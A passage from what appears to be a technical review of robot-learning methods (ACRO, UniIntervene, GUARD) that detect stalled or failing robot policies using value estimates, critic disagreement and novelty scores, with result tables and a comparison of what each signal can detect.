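| SimplerEnv, 240 trials | 49.6% | 60.0% |
| RoboCasa, 600 trials | 60.7% | 68.0% |
| Real robot, 60 trials | 43.3% | 65.0% |

In RoboCasa, ACRO succeeded in 70 trials where the unaided model failed, and failed in 26 where the unaided model succeeded. Lee, Kim and colleagues also tested retracing on a fixed schedule, a control that the video-streaming and electricity studies lacked. The fixed schedule retraced about as often as ACRO but succeeded in only 59.5% of trials, slightly worse than never intervening. ACRO also chose better places to return to, so its advantage does not come from timing alone.

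They then compared three triggers on 450 trials of three RoboCasa tasks, with longer time limits.

| Trigger | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate is low | 95.7% | 26.3% |
| Classifier using the last eight estimates | 96.3% | 29.1% |
| Forecast of future estimates | 96.3% | 27.0% |

Using the recent trend made almost no difference. One likely reason is that ACRO's critic takes the last eight observations as input, so even a single estimate reflects recent history.

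### UniIntervene: acting on stalled progress

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) argues that a single low value estimate is an unreliable trigger for intervention. Values often dip briefly while a robot makes contact, lines up a part or adjusts its grip, and then recover. The system therefore looks for stalled progress. It runs during training on a real robot arm, where a person would otherwise have to step in whenever the robot got stuck.

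A value network estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then computes

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where V is the current value and ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago. The sum covers the last eight changes, so R is positive when recent progress averages less than 0.005 per step, with newer steps counting more. The system intervenes when sigmoid(R) reaches 0.5, which happens when R reaches zero.

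| Last eight changes in value | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 each | −0.03 | Continue |
| 0 each | +0.03 | Intervene |
| Seven of +0.01, then −0.10 | +0.08 | Intervene |

The last row shows that the formula alone would also react to one sharp drop, which Deng and colleagues wanted to avoid. In practice, a trained network approximates R, and they also describe training the trigger on labelled examples of stalls, declines and drops that do not recover. The working system may therefore be less likely than the formula to react to a single drop.

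When it intervenes, the system looks up a similar past situation, picks a high-value state that followed it, and steers the arm toward that state. Deng and colleagues compared it with HiL-SERL, in which a person decides when to correct the robot, and with a version of HiL-SERL that adds a failure predictor. The table gives averages over five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel.

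| Method | Success after training | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HiL-SERL with failure predictor | 77% | 24.6% |
| HiL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The reduction in human work is large, while the gain in success is seven more successes in 100 test episodes. On two of the tasks, removing the trend-based trigger cut success from 95% to 85% and raised human control from 11.1% to 16.9% of steps. Unlike the ACRO comparison, this result supports using the trend. However, UniIntervene's value network judges each moment from the current images, so a single estimate contains less history.

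The value network has two output heads, and their estimates differed by less than 0.003 in every validation set. Yet on the insertion tasks, the average value was 0.53 for successful attempts and 0.09 for failed ones. Both heads gave the failed attempts low values on average, so a typical alarm based on the difference between the heads would have had little to detect.

### GUARD: separate scores for value and novelty

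Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, use critic disagreement and novelty for different purposes. Their system steers a robot hand whose policy learned by imitating demonstrations. A novelty detector trained on those demonstrations scores how unusual each new state is. GUARD subtracts this score from the reward, so five critics learn to estimate both future success and how far the hand will stray into unfamiliar states. It then nudges each action towards a higher value of

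mean of the critics − 0.5 × spread

The spread among the critics makes the value estimate more conservative, and the novelty score identifies unfamiliar states. Because novelty is part of the reward, the critics' mean can fall before the hand reaches an unfamiliar state, whereas a novelty detector alone would respond only once the hand was there.

The critics train on independent targets at first, which Gupta and colleagues say preserves their diversity. Once the steered hand starts practising, the critics switch to a shared pessimistic target. By the argument behind MSG, the spread in their estimates then leaves out uncertainty about later steps.

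On four simulated tasks, including hammering and opening a door, the average success rate rose from 60% to 96%. With random noise added to the hand's actions, it rose from 41% to 80%. With critics trained on task success alone, the rates reached 66% and 50%, so most of the gain depended on the novelty score.

Gupta and colleagues then trained the system in simulation and tested it on a real hand holding a screwdriver, with 20 trials per task. Success rose from 20% to 60% at rotating the screwdriver and from 70% to 95% at turning it upright with the palm down. With the palm up, success fell from 30% to 10%. The real screwdriver often twisted in a way that rarely happened in simulation, and the researchers suggest the critics could not predict this.

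### What each signal can detect

| Signal | Training data it needs | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimated cost | Labelled examples of harm | Before the action | Kinds of harm absent from the data |
| Critic disagreement | No examples of harm | Before the action | Familiar dangers and errors that all the critics share |
| Falling or stalled value | Successful and failed attempts | After progress has slowed | Sudden harm, and harm that does not affect success |
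| Novelty score | Normal operation only | On reaching an unfamiliar state | Familiar dangers |

Waiting for a downward trend in value delays detection, which matters most when harm is sudden or permanent. ACRO's eight estimates span 28 steps in SimplerEnv and 70 in RoboCasa. This delay leaves time to retry a clumsy grasp but not to prevent a collision, and retracing the arm's path does not put a dropped object back. A low estimate for the proposed action can come earlier, as ACRO's simplest trigger shows, but only if the critic has learned that such actions fail.

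If the task reward ignores spills, the value estimate may stay high while a robot spills a drink on the way to putting the cup in the right place. A cost critic could detect the spill if someone had labelled spills as costly, and ensemble disagreement might detect it if the movement were unfamiliar.

None of these studies compares a cost critic, critic disagreement and a value trend on the same failures. Lee, Kim and colleagues compared the level and trend of one critic's estimates. Shithil and Liu compared ways of measuring uncertainty in a safety critic. Gupta and colleagues compared how well several steering signals detected failures on the door task. GUARD's signal did best, but they did not test the critics' spread on its own. Researchers could make a fuller comparison fairly easily by computing every signal on the same recorded attempts and setting each threshold to give the same false-alarm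 rate.
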